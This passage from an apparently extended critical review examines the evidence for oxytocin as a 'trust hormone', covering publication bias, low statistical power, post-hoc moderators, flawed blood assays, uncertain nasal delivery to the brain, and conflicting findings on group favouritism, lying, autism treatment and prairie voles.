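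Oxytocin had a significant average effect in only one of the 25 tasks, the original envelope task. About one such result would be expected by chance. But four of the laboratory's five published articles reported effects of oxytocin, and the only one that reported none was the failed envelope replication. Journals had twice rejected the laboratory's paper on compassion, and twice rejected another on whether people want something more when they see others looking at it. A paper on conformity was rejected once, and so was the envelope replication before a second journal accepted it.

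When the laboratory pooled its results on behaviour, emotion and thinking, the average effect (*d*) was 0.003, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.10. This average combines very different outcomes, so real effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Most participants also did several tasks, and if their results were correlated, the interval is too narrow. For trust alone, the pooled effect was 0.04, with a much wider interval from −0.22 to 0.30.

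The laboratory also withdrew its support for its other positive 2010 result on trust, from the study with online partners. The original analysis had treated repeated decisions by the same man as if they came from different people. A corrected analysis found a significant effect only when the partner was a computer, which fits the criticism Nave and colleagues had made.

Lane and colleagues put their publication rate at 38.5 per cent, or five published articles for 13 outcomes. They estimated that if other laboratories were similar, around 1,000 oxytocin studies might be unpublished. The direction of the bias is much clearer than its size. The estimate of 1,000 is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates from one laboratory and divides articles by outcomes, although a single article can report several outcomes.

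### Why low power produces false findings

Selective publication does more damage when studies are small. Earlier meta-analyses had found an average effect of *d* = 0.28 in healthy people. In *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for the Interpretation of Intranasal Oxytocin Studies*, Walum, Waldman and Young (2016) calculated that the average study had only a 16 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. In clinical trials, the average effect was 0.32 and the average chance of detecting it was 12 per cent.

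They then asked how often a significant result reflects a true effect. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true in the first place. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are true. With 16 per cent power, they will detect 16 of the true effects. At the usual threshold, 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses will also produce a significant result, which makes 45 false positives. The positive predictive value is then

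16/(16 + 45) ≈ 26 per cent.

So about three out of four significant findings would be false, even if every researcher analysed the data honestly and published everything. With 80 per cent power, researchers would detect 80 of the 100 true effects and still get 45 false positives, so 64 per cent of significant findings would be true.

If flexible analysis or selective reporting turns a fifth of the non-significant results into significant ones, studies with 16 per cent power gain about 17 true positives from the 84 true effects they had missed. They also gain 171 false positives from the 855 false hypotheses that had correctly come out negative. The positive predictive value falls to 33/249, or about 13 per cent.

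Lane and colleagues quote Walum's estimate that more than 80 per cent of positive findings in the field are false, but this depends heavily on the assumptions. With 16 per cent power and no bias, the estimate holds only if fewer than about one in 14 of the tested hypotheses are true. If half were true, 24 per cent of positive findings would be false. Nobody knows the real proportion, but researchers have tested oxytocin against almost every kind of social behaviour, so probably fewer than half of their hypotheses are true.

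Low power also inflates estimates when researchers do find a true effect. If the true effect is 0.28, every significant estimate in the right direction from a typical study of 57 people will be at least 1.9 times the true effect, and the average one will be about 0.67. A second team that bases its sample size on the published estimate will recruit far too few people.

The average of 0.28 comes from the same published literature, so it is probably too high as well, which would make the real power even lower. The warnings seem to have had little immediate effect. *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered* (Quintana, 2020) examined 107 studies and found an average power of 12.2 per cent, with no noticeable improvement over eight years. But weak studies cannot prove that oxytocin does nothing either. Quintana also checked 26 meta-analyses that had found no significant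 effect, and none could rule out an effect as small as 0.1.

### Effects that appear only in some people

When a study finds no effect on average, researchers can still look for one in some of the participants. A characteristic of a person or situation that changes an effect is called a moderator, and researchers test for one statistically by testing for an interaction. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* (2019) lists several examples from research on trust. One experiment found that oxytocin increased trust only in Democrats who were not very trusting to begin with. Another found that it increased trust in participants whom other players had excluded from a ball game, but only if the exclusion had upset them.

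Several members of the Louvain laboratory later helped to count such tests in a review of 127 studies of healthy adults, *How can intranasal oxytocin research be trusted?* (Mierop, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2020). The review found 829 tests of interactions with oxytocin, an average of 6.5 per study. Of these tests, 26 per cent were significant, and 91 per cent of the studies had at least one significant interaction.

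Chance alone should make only about 5 per cent of the tests significant, so the 26 per cent needs an explanation. Either many of the interactions are real, or researchers tested more of them than they reported. If they were real, larger studies should detect them more often, but Mierop and colleagues found that the share of significant results did not rise with sample size. Real effects should also reappear when researchers test for them again. Researchers had tested 257 of the 467 combinations of moderator and outcome in the review only once. Where they had tested a combination repeatedly, the later results mostly failed to confirm the earlier ones.

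In 72 other tests in the review, researchers had measured people before and after the spray and asked simply whether oxytocin changed the outcome. Only 8 per cent of those tests gave significant results. The rate was more than three times as high when researchers could choose among moderators.

Mierop and colleagues estimate that only about 26 of the 829 interactions are both significant and real. This assumes that one hypothesis in ten is true and that bias turns 80 per cent of results that would have been negative into positive ones. They set bias that high to match the 91 per cent of studies with a significant interaction. But a study that reports six or seven tests has many chances to get one, so the share of individual tests that are significant, 26 per cent, is arguably the better guide, and it implies much less bias. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, though the failure to replicate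 does not depend on it.

Researchers continue to report new factors that may change oxytocin's effects. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a double-blind experiment by Nina Marsh and others in which 54 men could give some of their 60 euros to strangers. Among men who reported more adversity in childhood, those on placebo gave 8.22 euros on average and those on oxytocin gave 15.68. Among men who reported less adversity, oxytocin seemed to reduce giving, with averages of 20.01 euros on placebo and 9.46 on oxytocin.

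If the four groups were about equal in size, each of these averages came from 13 or 14 men, and the overall effect of oxytocin was close to zero. With such small groups, the hormone's effects on the two kinds of men would have to differ by more than one standard deviation for the difference to be significant in a simple comparison. The proposed explanation is that oxytocin moves some people towards an ideal level of social sensitivity and pushes others past it. That could be true, but it is also compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change in almost any group. Marsh told Dolan that the result needs to be replicated in larger and more diverse samples.

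### When a moderator is good evidence

It is reasonable to expect oxytocin to work differently in different people. Mierop and colleagues attribute the best-known version of this idea to Jennifer Bartz and others, who argued in 2011 that researchers should ask when, rather than whether, oxytocin improves social cognition. Declerck and colleagues suspected that the hormone makes people more attentive to social signals. If so, it should increase trust when the signals are friendly and reduce it when they are hostile, and the average over both situations could be zero even if oxytocin had a strong effect in each.

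This reply can explain away almost any failed experiment, because some difference in the people or the situation will nearly always separate a study that found an effect from one that did not. Lane and colleagues, for example, mention that the psychology laboratory may have felt warmer than the hospital. They therefore ask for a theory that predicts in advance when oxytocin will work.

A moderator predicted in advance is better evidence than one found afterwards because readers know how many chances the researchers had to find it. Suppose oxytocin does nothing. If researchers register one moderator, one outcome and the direction of the effect, they have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If they instead test 20 unrelated moderators after seeing the data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 per cent. If they report only the successful one, readers cannot tell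 that it wasn't predicted. A moderator found afterwards can still be real, but it needs new participants to confirm it, as Vogt and colleagues recognised about a low disposition to trust.

Researchers can report a misleading moderator without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Reproducibility in social neuroendocrinology*, Schultheiss and Mehta describe Schultheiss's first hormone study. He expected winning a contest to raise testosterone in men with a strong need for power, but he tested 42 men and found no such effect. After checking the data for errors, he tried other ways of scoring the men's need for power until one produced a highly significant interaction. The published paper did not mention the unsuccessful attempts. Some of the correlations behind that interaction were close to 0.90, in groups as small as five. Later studies with more participants found the simpler pattern he had first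 predicted, although one found it reversed in men.

Some researchers defend the search for moderators as a first step. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses* (2022) reports effects with *p*-values of 0.048 and 0.049 that were not significant after correction for the number of tests. It argues that at an early stage, missing an important finding may be worse than reporting a false one. That argument is fair if someone later tests the finding properly, but the review by Mierop and colleagues shows that in oxytocin research this has usually not happened.

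### Citations after the failed replications

Researchers kept citing the original studies after the critical ones appeared. In about 2018, Google Scholar listed 377 works from 2017 onwards that cited the 2005 trust experiment, and 49 that cited the 2015 review by Nave and colleagues. At least 328 of the 377 therefore cited the experiment without the review. The imbalance is large, although citing the experiment does not always mean endorsing it, and some of these works may have mentioned other failed replications.

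The 2020 registered replication did not settle the matter either. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* (2021) described oxytocin as "recognized to play a biological role in trust in humans" and reported another effect in a subgroup. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022) mapped citations among papers on the hormone and found that the 2005 experiment was the most cited in a cluster of 453 papers, mostly about the nasal spray.

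The Louvain laboratory's positive papers also remain in print. Neuroskeptic argued in Discover's *Psychologists throw open the file drawer* (2016) that the laboratory should not retract them, because scientists would be less willing to change their minds if doing so meant withdrawing their earlier work. The laboratory has published its negative results too, so future meta-analyses can include both. But a reader who finds only the 2010 envelope paper will see only its claim that oxytocin makes people 44 times more trusting.

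## Measuring oxytocin in blood and getting it into the brain

Larger samples and complete reporting cannot correct for wrong measurements or doses. Many researchers who compared oxytocin levels in people's blood with their behaviour used a test that also responds to other substances, and those who gave people the spray did not know how much oxytocin reached the brain.

### How a blood test for oxytocin works

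Laboratories usually measure oxytocin with an immunoassay. This test uses antibodies, which are proteins that bind to molecules of a particular shape. The laboratory mixes the sample with a small amount of antibody and a fixed amount of labelled oxytocin. The label is radioactive in a radioimmunoassay, and an enzyme that produces a colour in an ELISA. The labelled oxytocin competes with any oxytocin in the sample for places on the antibody, so the more oxytocin the sample contains, the less label binds. The laboratory measures the bound label and converts the result into a concentration using a curve drawn from samples of known concentration.

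Anything else that keeps the label off the antibody therefore counts as oxytocin. Suppose 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of oxytocin per millilitre halves the bound label. If other proteins in the sample block half of the antibody, the laboratory will report 10 picograms per millilitre even if the sample contains no oxytocin. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* explains that plasma, the liquid part of blood, is full of large proteins, including people's own antibodies, and that some of them interfere in this way. Extraction removes these large molecules before the test.

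Tabak, Leng and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in human oxytocin measurement*, cite a meta-analysis with the following average levels, in picograms per millilitre.

| Sample | Without extraction | With extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 275.61 | 4.75 |
| Urine | 47.42 | 13.20 |
| Saliva | 4.92 | 3.15 |
| Spinal fluid | 17.31 | 17.29 |

Extraction lowers the oxytocin reading in blood by a factor of almost 60 but doesn't change the reading in spinal fluid. If extraction simply destroyed oxytocin, both readings should fall. Nave and colleagues estimate that readings from unextracted blood are 10 to 1,000 times too high, depending on the study.

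A 2011 comparison by Angela Szeto and others found a correlation of only 0.09 between readings from extracted and unextracted samples. This is a more serious problem than a constant overestimate, which would still give higher readings to people with more oxytocin. Another study found a correlation of 0.89, so the problem may depend on the test and the samples.

The most direct way to check an oxytocin test is to add a known amount of oxytocin and see whether the reading rises by that amount. Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust*, did this with plasma from 13 people, adding 10 picograms per millilitre. With extraction, both an ELISA and a radioimmunoassay recovered close to the full amount. Without extraction, the ELISA readings varied so widely that the analysis found no reliable effect of the added oxytocin.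 The radioimmunoassay still detected an increase but consistently underestimated it, so Nave and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that both tests missed the increase without extraction.

Even with extraction, the two tests gave very different averages for the same people's untreated plasma: 14.0 picograms per millilitre with the ELISA and 1.1 with the radioimmunoassay. The tests did rank people's oxytocin levels in roughly the same order.

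### The case for skipping extraction

Some researchers reply that extraction removes real oxytocin that is bound to proteins. *Longitudinal tracking of human plasma oxytocin suggests complex responses to moral elevation* (2021) defends unextracted readings partly for this reason. Others have suggested that bound oxytocin might indicate a person's long-term output of the hormone, much as hair samples do for the stress hormone cortisol.

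The best evidence for a large pool of bound oxytocin came from mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. One team used a chemical treatment to free any bound oxytocin from plasma and reported 500 to 1,200 picograms per millilitre. A second team used the same treatment and at first also found very high levels. When it narrowed the range of masses it accepted, the signal disappeared, because it had come from other molecules of almost the same mass. A bound pool may still exist, but Tabak and colleagues point out that the proteins involved would vary from person to person, so nobody could say what a high reading meant. Readings from extracted samples, by contrast, agree with tests of the hormone's biological activity.

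There is also a practical reason for skipping extraction. *OXTR-Related Markers in Clinical Depression* (2021) used extraction at first, but most of the readings fell near or below the lowest level the kit could detect. The study went back to unextracted plasma, which gave readings in the measurable range. But if a kit cannot detect normal levels of oxytocin, leaving in substances that raise the reading does not make the kit more sensitive to the hormone.

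The manufacturers' own checks also leave open whether their kits measure oxytocin accurately in human plasma. *Dysregulation of Hypothalamic Gene Expression and the Oxytocinergic System by Soybean Oil*, a mouse study, lists figures for a widely used ELISA from the company Enzo. The kit responds 7 to 7.5 per cent as strongly to two close chemical relatives of oxytocin as to oxytocin itself, and hardly at all to other related molecules. That is a good result, but the list does not cover the proteins that interfere in human plasma, which are not chemical relatives of oxytocin.

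### Blood levels and trust

The first study to link oxytocin in the blood with the trust game appeared in 2005, the same year as the spray experiment. Zak, Kurzban and Matzner reported that oxytocin was higher in trustees who received money as a deliberate act of trust than in those who received the same amount but not as an act of trust. According to Nave and colleagues, though, the blood levels of the 96 participants did not predict how much investors sent, but correlated weakly with how much trustees returned (one-sided *p* = 0.021). The spray experiment found the opposite pattern, an effect on what investors sent but none on what trustees returned. The blood samples were also unextracted, so it is unclear whether the correlation had anything to do with oxytocin.

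*U-Shaped Relation between Plasma Oxytocin Levels and Behavior in the Trust Game* (Zhong, Monakhov and colleagues, 2012) reports a later, much larger study in Singapore, in which 1,158 students played the game and gave blood several days afterwards. The average reading, using the Enzo kit without extraction, was 214 picograms per millilitre. After testing the same maker's kit with extraction, Christensen and colleagues judged that any normal level above 40 was suspect.

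Zhong and colleagues found no straight-line relationship between the readings and trust, but they did find a significant U-shaped one. Students with readings in the top and bottom fifths sent about 16 per cent more than those in the middle fifth. The curve explained 1 per cent of the variation in the amounts sent. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, it was significant only in men.

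The researchers suggested that people with low oxytocin trust strangers because they are less sensitive to the risk of betrayal, and people with high oxytocin trust them because they enjoy social contact more. Hormones do sometimes have U-shaped effects, which gave the researchers a reason to test for one. But they also noted that the 2005 data might show an upside-down U. An explanation in which both low and high levels produce trust is hard to refute.

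The size of the study does little to help. Suppose that oxytocin really does correlate with trust at 0.3, that the readings correlate with oxytocin at 0.09, as in Szeto's comparison, and that the interfering proteins have nothing to do with trust. The expected correlation between the readings and trust is then

0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027.

Researchers would need nearly 11,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the relationship between oxytocin and trust, compared with about 85 if they could measure oxytocin perfectly. A false positive is worse. If the interfering proteins vary with something that also affects trust, such as health, a large sample will reliably show a relationship between the measurement and trust, which researchers will wrongly attribute to oxytocin.

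Zhong and colleagues acknowledged the dispute over extraction as a possible limitation. They also cited evidence that a person's oxytocin level is very stable, with readings in early pregnancy and after birth correlating at more than 0.9. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* says the study behind that figure also used unextracted plasma. Oxytocin disappears from the blood within minutes, and readings from extracted plasma vary considerably in the same person, so this stability arguably suggests that the test was measuring something else.

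After their test with added oxytocin, Christensen and colleagues looked for the link with trust using extracted plasma. Each of 82 people gave 12 blood samples over about six hours while playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. A player who trusted the wrong partner could lose up to 60 dollars. Oxytocin levels did not predict trusting or trustworthy behaviour, and were no different when people played with a friend or relative than with a stranger. This is the best of the three blood studies, but with 82 people it could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.3.

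Later researchers have often measured oxytocin in saliva, which is easier to collect than blood. *Is oxytocin a trust hormone?* (2022) reports that oxytocin in saliva is associated with caution but not with general trust. Saliva contains less interfering protein than blood, but Tabak and colleagues report that oxytocin levels in the two have correlations of only 0.10 to 0.59, compared with more than 0.9 for cortisol. Even an accurate blood test may reveal little about oxytocin in the brain. Tabak and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no correlation between levels in blood and spinal fluid in people or animals at rest.

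### From the nose to the brain

The blood-brain barrier keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The cells lining the brain's blood vessels join so tightly that proteins and peptides cannot pass between them, according to *Intranasal Drug Delivery in Neuropharmacology* (2026). Oxytocin is a peptide, a chain of nine amino acids, and animal research suggests that only about 0.01 per cent of an injected dose crosses the barrier. A nasal spray is appealing because the hormone might travel to the brain along the olfactory and trigeminal nerves, which run there from the lining of the nose.

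Most researchers who used the spray justified it with a single experiment from 2002, in which Born and others gave people a different peptide, vasopressin. After a dose of 80 international units, vasopressin in the spinal fluid rose up to fourfold within ten minutes. After 40 units, the rise took up to an hour. The usual dose of oxytocin is 24 units. As of 2015, Nave and colleagues knew of no independent replication of the vasopressin result.

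Vasopressin was a poor precedent. Early trials of a vasopressin spray for memory problems looked promising, but larger ones failed. Researchers found that very little of the hormone entered the brain, and that vasopressin given outside the brain raises blood pressure, which increases animals' arousal and so distorts memory tests. Oxytocin could have similar effects, since it has receptors in the heart, the kidneys and most other organs.

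### Three men at 75 minutes

In 2013, Striepens, Kendrick and colleagues reported the first test of how the oxytocin spray affects human spinal fluid, in *Elevated cerebrospinal fluid and blood concentrations of oxytocin following its intranasal administration*. They studied 15 male patients who were having a lumbar puncture for medical reasons. Eleven took 24 units of oxytocin and four took a placebo. Doctors could sample each man's spinal fluid only once, so the researchers divided the treated men among three sampling times.

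| Minutes after the spray | Men given oxytocin | Men given placebo | Oxytocin in spinal fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 1 | No detectable rise |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | No detectable rise |
| 75 | 3 | 1 | More than 60 per cent above placebo |

The evidence that the spray raises oxytocin in human spinal fluid therefore came from three men. Nave and colleagues object that the statistical method was unsuitable for so few people, and Striepens and colleagues concede that these three may have absorbed the spray unusually well. The timing is also a problem, because researchers typically begin behavioural tests about 45 minutes after the spray, and the 2005 trust game began after 50. Striepens and colleagues estimate that the fluid takes only five or ten minutes to reach the lower back. Oxytocin levels in the blood, by contrast, peaked after 15 minutes and fell back by 75.

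The experiment also could not show whether the extra oxytocin had travelled from the nose or the spray had prompted the brain to release more of its own.

### Newer evidence on delivery

To tell added oxytocin from the body's own, researchers have since given macaques oxytocin made with a heavier form of hydrogen. *Labeled oxytocin administered via the intranasal route reaches the brain* (2020) reports finding this labelled hormone in four brain regions along the paths of the two nerves two hours after a nasal dose, but not after an injection into the blood. This is good evidence for a direct route. But *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* points out that the monkeys in which the labelled hormone was found had received 80 units, more than three times the human dose, even though they are much smaller than humans. None of it appeared in their spinal fluid or in the amygdala, a region that features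 in many explanations of oxytocin's social effects.

Tests with ordinary oxytocin in monkeys gave mixed results. In *CSF and Blood Oxytocin Concentration Changes following Intranasal Delivery in Macaque*, Dal Monte, Noble and colleagues (2014) gave 15 animals oxytocin by both spray and nebulizer, which produces a fine mist, and levels in spinal fluid rose. Another team found a rise with the nebulizer but not with the spray.

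Quintana, Lischke and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research*, make the fullest case for nasal sprays. They cite a rat study in which more than 95 per cent of the added oxytocin in the brain had come directly from the nose, although this figure doesn't show how much of the dose reached the brain. They also describe experiments in which people had similar blood levels after a nasal dose and an injection, yet only the nasal dose affected brain activity and social judgements. This suggests that the hormone was not working through the blood.

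In a later experiment with an injection ten times as large, both the injection and the nasal spray reduced blood flow in the amygdala. *Navigating Central Oxytocin Transport* (2024) reports that the rise in blood oxytocin could explain this reduction. Some other brain regions responded only to the spray. The spray may well act both directly on the brain and through the rest of the body.

The amount of oxytocin that reaches the brain matters more than whether any does. Tabak and colleagues estimate that no more than 0.005 per cent of a dose reaches the spinal fluid. For a dose of 24 units, or about 40 micrograms, that is at most 2 nanograms. Spread evenly through the roughly 150 millilitres of fluid around an adult's brain and spinal cord, 2 nanograms would add about 13 picograms per millilitre to the 19 that Striepens and colleagues found in their placebo group. Even a tiny share of the dose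 could therefore raise the level noticeably. Quintana and colleagues cite a pig study in which the share was 0.1 per cent, 20 times as high. Neither figure shows how much oxytocin reaches the relevant receptors, or whether it is enough to change behaviour.

Animal experiments with very large doses are weak evidence about the doses people take. In *Intranasal oxytocin suppresses seizure-like behaviors in a mouse model of NGLY1 deficiency* (2024), brain levels rose within five minutes, but the mice received at least 6,000 units per kilogram. A 70-kilogram man who takes 24 units receives about 0.34 units per kilogram. Other researchers are trying to improve delivery with tiny polymer particles, which the trust experiments did not use. *Design of Experiments (DoE)‐Optimized Polymeric Oxytocin Nanoparticles for Enhanced Nose‐to‐Brain Delivery* (2025) reports that more of the hormone reached the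 brains of mice when the particles carried it through the nose than when the same particles entered through a vein.

The right dose and timing are also unsettled. In one brain-scanning study, 24 units reduced the amygdala's response to fearful faces, 12 units did nothing and 48 units increased the response. The effect appeared 45 minutes after the spray but not after 15 or 75. In another study, which used a different device, 8 units had an effect and 24 did not. The 45-minute result is hard to reconcile with the spinal-fluid study, in which levels had not risen by 45 minutes but had by 75. Levels in fluid from the lower back may not reflect levels in the amygdala, or the oxytocin may have acted through the blood. In most adults, airflow also alternates between the nostrils over the course of hours, and *Nasal dominance potentiates intranasal oxytocin’s anxiolytic effects* (2025) links this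 cycle to how strongly the spray reduces anxiety.

Some recent papers claim more than this evidence supports. *Oxytocin*, an endocrinology review from November 2025, describes nasal delivery to the brain as "efficient", and Nærland and Quintana (2021), in *How to improve oxytocin research for autism*, treat the rat study as confirmation of the direct route. It is now fairly clear that some oxytocin can reach the brain through the nose, but not that a standard dose delivers enough of it to the right places by the time people play a trust game.

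This uncertainty does not invalidate the randomised experiments, because a real difference between the spray and placebo groups is due to the spray, whatever route the hormone took. But the claim that oxytocin affects trust by acting on the brain needs separate evidence. Failed replications are also harder to interpret, because oxytocin may have no effect on trust or too little of it may have reached the brain.

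### Two questions for any claimed mechanism

Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism for trust, or for honesty, needs to show that their instrument measures what they say it measures and that their intervention changed what they say it changed. Showing the first does not guarantee the second. For example, an accurate blood test will show a rise in oxytocin after a nasal spray even if none has reached the brain.

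A researcher can test a lie-detection probe on cases where there is independent evidence that the language model is lying, alongside honest answers in similar words. This is the equivalent of adding a known amount of oxytocin to a sample. With steering, the researcher knows how much of a vector was added but is less sure what it represents. An oxytocin spray contains oxytocin, but the only reason to call a vector "honesty" is the method that produced it. If that method picked up politeness or caution instead, the researcher has added a precise amount of that to the model.

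## Findings that do not fit the name "trust hormone"

The name "trust hormone" implies that oxytocin affects trust more than it affects other things, and perhaps that trust depends on it. Oxytocin spray could increase transfers in the trust game even if neither is true, just as coffee can make people talkative without acting specifically on conversation. From 2010 onwards, researchers reported several results that seemed to contradict the name. Many come from the same period as the trust finding and from similarly small experiments, so they need the same scrutiny.

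### Favouring one's own group

In 2010 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and others published experiments on men in competing teams of three. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (Triki, Daughters and De Dreu, 2022) explains that each man could contribute money to two pools. Both benefited his own team equally, but the second also took money from the other team. *The chemical that fosters team loyalty* (Pinker, 2011) reports that 58 per cent of the men on oxytocin invested in their team and 17 per cent in themselves, compared with 20 and 50 per cent on placebo. The remaining 25 per cent on oxytocin and 30 per cent on placebo presumably chose the pool that hurt the other team. Oxytocin therefore seems to have increased the men's loyalty to their own team but not their hostility to the other.

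De Dreu told Pinker that employers could make staff more loyal by giving them time and space to socialise, because sharing time and secrets releases oxytocin. An experiment with a nasal spray does not support that advice, just as the trust experiment did not support the advice to give eight hugs a day.

A year later De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2011) reported five more experiments in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism*. Two used the Implicit Association Test, in which researchers infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. In two others, men decided whether to sacrifice one person, from their own group or another, to save several. Oxytocin increased favouritism towards the men's own group and, to a lesser extent, negative treatment of outsiders. The researchers concluded that the hormone has a role in "intergroup conflict and violence", although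 sorting words and answering hypothetical questions are very different from committing violence.

Later results were mixed. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, call the findings inconsistent. In their experiment, 204 men and women played 30 rounds of a game between rival pairs. Men whose testosterone changed more in one direction were more willing to sacrifice money for their partner, and oxytocin weakened this link. Women showed a different pattern. The difference between men and women had an odds ratio of 5.11, but the team calculated that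 the study could reliably detect only odds ratios above 6.71, and it had not registered its analysis in advance.

De Dreu's view has also become more qualified. He, Triki and colleagues argue that oxytocin makes people care more about their own group and defend it against threats, but usually doesn't make them dislike outsiders. They concede that some experiments also found more concern for outsiders, though the increase was rarely as large as it was for insiders.

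### Lying for the group

Shaul Shalvi and De Dreu tested more directly whether the hormone deserved its moral reputation in *Oxytocin promotes group-serving dishonesty* (2014). They put 60 men into teams of three. Each man silently predicted a coin toss, saw the result, and reported whether he had been right. According to Ben-Gurion University, there were ten tosses, and each correct prediction earned 30 euro cents, which the team split equally. The researchers couldn't check any man's answers, so they could detect lying only in the averages.

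According to Wilcox (2014), in *Trust the "trust hormone"?*, men on oxytocin said that about 80 per cent of their predictions were right. Honest men would have reported about 50 per cent, so the men on oxytocin lied about roughly 60 per cent of their wrong predictions. Men on placebo also lied, but less often and more slowly. The two groups differed when they could gain money but not when they could lose it. Oxytocin made no difference in a control condition, also with 60 men, in which each man's answers affected only his own earnings.

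De Dreu told Yong, in *Oxytocin Boosts Dishonesty*, that this was "the best evidence yet that oxytocin is not the 'moral molecule'". But the evidence that oxytocin promotes only lies that help a group has the same weakness as the comparison between the trust and risk games. Each of the four groups had about 30 men, so oxytocin's effect on lying for the team would have to exceed its effect on lying for oneself by about 0.7 standard deviations for the difference to be significant.

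A later study, *The Detrimental Effects of Oxytocin-Induced Conformity on Dishonesty in Competition* (Aydogan, Jobst and colleagues, 2017), had 120 men toss a coin and report how often it landed on tails. When each man was paid according to his own report, oxytocin had no effect. When he competed with another man for a prize, it seemed to increase lying. The researchers estimated that 80 per cent of the men on oxytocin were lying as much as possible, against 60 per cent on placebo (*p* = 0.003).

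That result is weaker than it looks. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 60 men on oxytocin and 46 of the 60 on placebo reported the maximum of two tails. If oxytocin did nothing, a gap of at least five men would occur about one time in three. The reported *p*-value is much smaller and matches a test that treats the estimated numbers of full liars, partial liars and honest men as actual counts. The experiment also suggests a different motive for lying from the one in 2014. Men on oxytocin expected more of the others to lie, whereas Shalvi and De Dreu had found that such expectations did not necessarily explain the lying. A lie in the competition also took money from a fellow participant, so it did not serve a group.

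*The role of oxytocin on self‐serving lying* (Sindermann, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reported an effect where the 2014 control condition had found none. In Chengdu, 161 men each rolled a die three times under a cup and typed in the numbers. A roll of one to five paid that many units of money and a six paid nothing, so honest men would claim 2.5 units per roll on average. Men on placebo claimed 2.51 and men on oxytocin 2.88 (*p* = 0.024), but a comparison of all the reported numbers was not significant (*p* = 0.089). The tests also treated the 483 rolls as separate observations, which is harmless if everyone is honest but exaggerates the evidence if the same men lie repeatedly.

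Neither experiment repeats the 2014 one exactly. All three reported more lying under oxytocin, but in different circumstances. Chance findings among many possible moderators would also look like this.

Even a solid effect on lying would not settle whether oxytocin increases trust, because a person can trust others more while deserving their trust less. The 2005 experiment had already separated the two. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* argues that a hormone with a fundamental role in trust should not promote behaviour that damages trust, such as lying, but the lying experiments count mainly against Zak's broader claim that oxytocin is the "moral molecule".

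### Six months of oxytocin for autistic children

Oxytocin's reputation as a social hormone also led doctors and parents to try it as a treatment for autism. Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues (2021), in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, cite the 2005 trust experiment among the reasons for testing it. They enrolled 290 people aged 3 to 17 and gave them oxytocin or a placebo every day for 24 weeks. The target dose was 48 units a day, twice the single dose usually given to volunteers. Caregivers rated social withdrawal on a scale from 0 to 39.

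Scores fell by 3.7 points with oxytocin and 3.5 with placebo, a difference of 0.2 points in favour of oxytocin. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 points better to 1.0 worse. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter to patients, so the trial rules out a benefit of that size. Without a placebo group, they might have credited the spray with the whole 3.7-point fall. The blinding seems to have worked, since 49 per cent of the main caregivers guessed correctly which spray the child had received.

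An earlier, smaller trial had found a benefit only after adjusting for the children's initial blood levels of oxytocin. Sikich and colleagues made a similar adjustment and found no benefit. The limitations they list include an unvalidated, modified scale and children whose initial scores left little room for improvement. But children with higher initial scores, who had more room to improve, did not benefit either.

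This trial is much stronger evidence than most of the research on healthy volunteers. It counts against the idea that regular oxytocin makes people generally more sociable, at least in this group. It does not show whether one dose makes a distrustful man send more money to a stranger, because caregivers rated withdrawal, not trust, and months of treatment may not act like a single dose.

### Voles without the receptor

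The animal evidence behind the trust hypothesis also became less clear. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. Tests with a radioactive tracer detected no receptor binding in the voles' brains. After a week with a mate, each vole could divide three hours between the mate and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with strangers, as normal voles do. Mothers without the receptor gave birth and nursed, but fewer of their pups survived and the survivors weighed less.

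Three laboratories, using two designs of test chamber between them, got the same basic result, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one set-up. Berendzen and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile it with the older experiments, in which oxytocin promoted pair bonds and drugs that block its receptor prevented them. Voles that grow up without the receptor may develop another way to bond, although the team found no increase in oxytocin or in vasopressin, a closely related hormone. The drugs may also have affected other receptors. Oxytocin can act on a vasopressin receptor, so it might promote bonding even in an animal that lacks the oxytocin receptor.

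After this result, oxytocin's role in animal attachment, which helped inspire the trust hypothesis, looks less fundamental than it did in 2005. But the result does not show that oxytocin has no effect on bonding in a normal vole, and it is not direct evidence about whether people trust strangers with money.

### Four accounts and a game of dice

Researchers have proposed several general accounts of what oxytocin does. The simplest is the prosocial account, in which the hormone makes people care more about others, or at least about their own group. Another is that oxytocin reduces anxiety, including the fear of betrayal, so people take social risks they would otherwise avoid. The social salience account holds that it makes people pay more attention to social cues, whether friendly or hostile. In the newest account, Nærland and Quintana propose that oxytocin supports allostasis, the adjustment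 of body and behaviour in anticipation of change, in both social and non-social situations. They point out that oxytocin receptors are common in brain regions involved in learning, reward and metabolism as well as in those that process social information.

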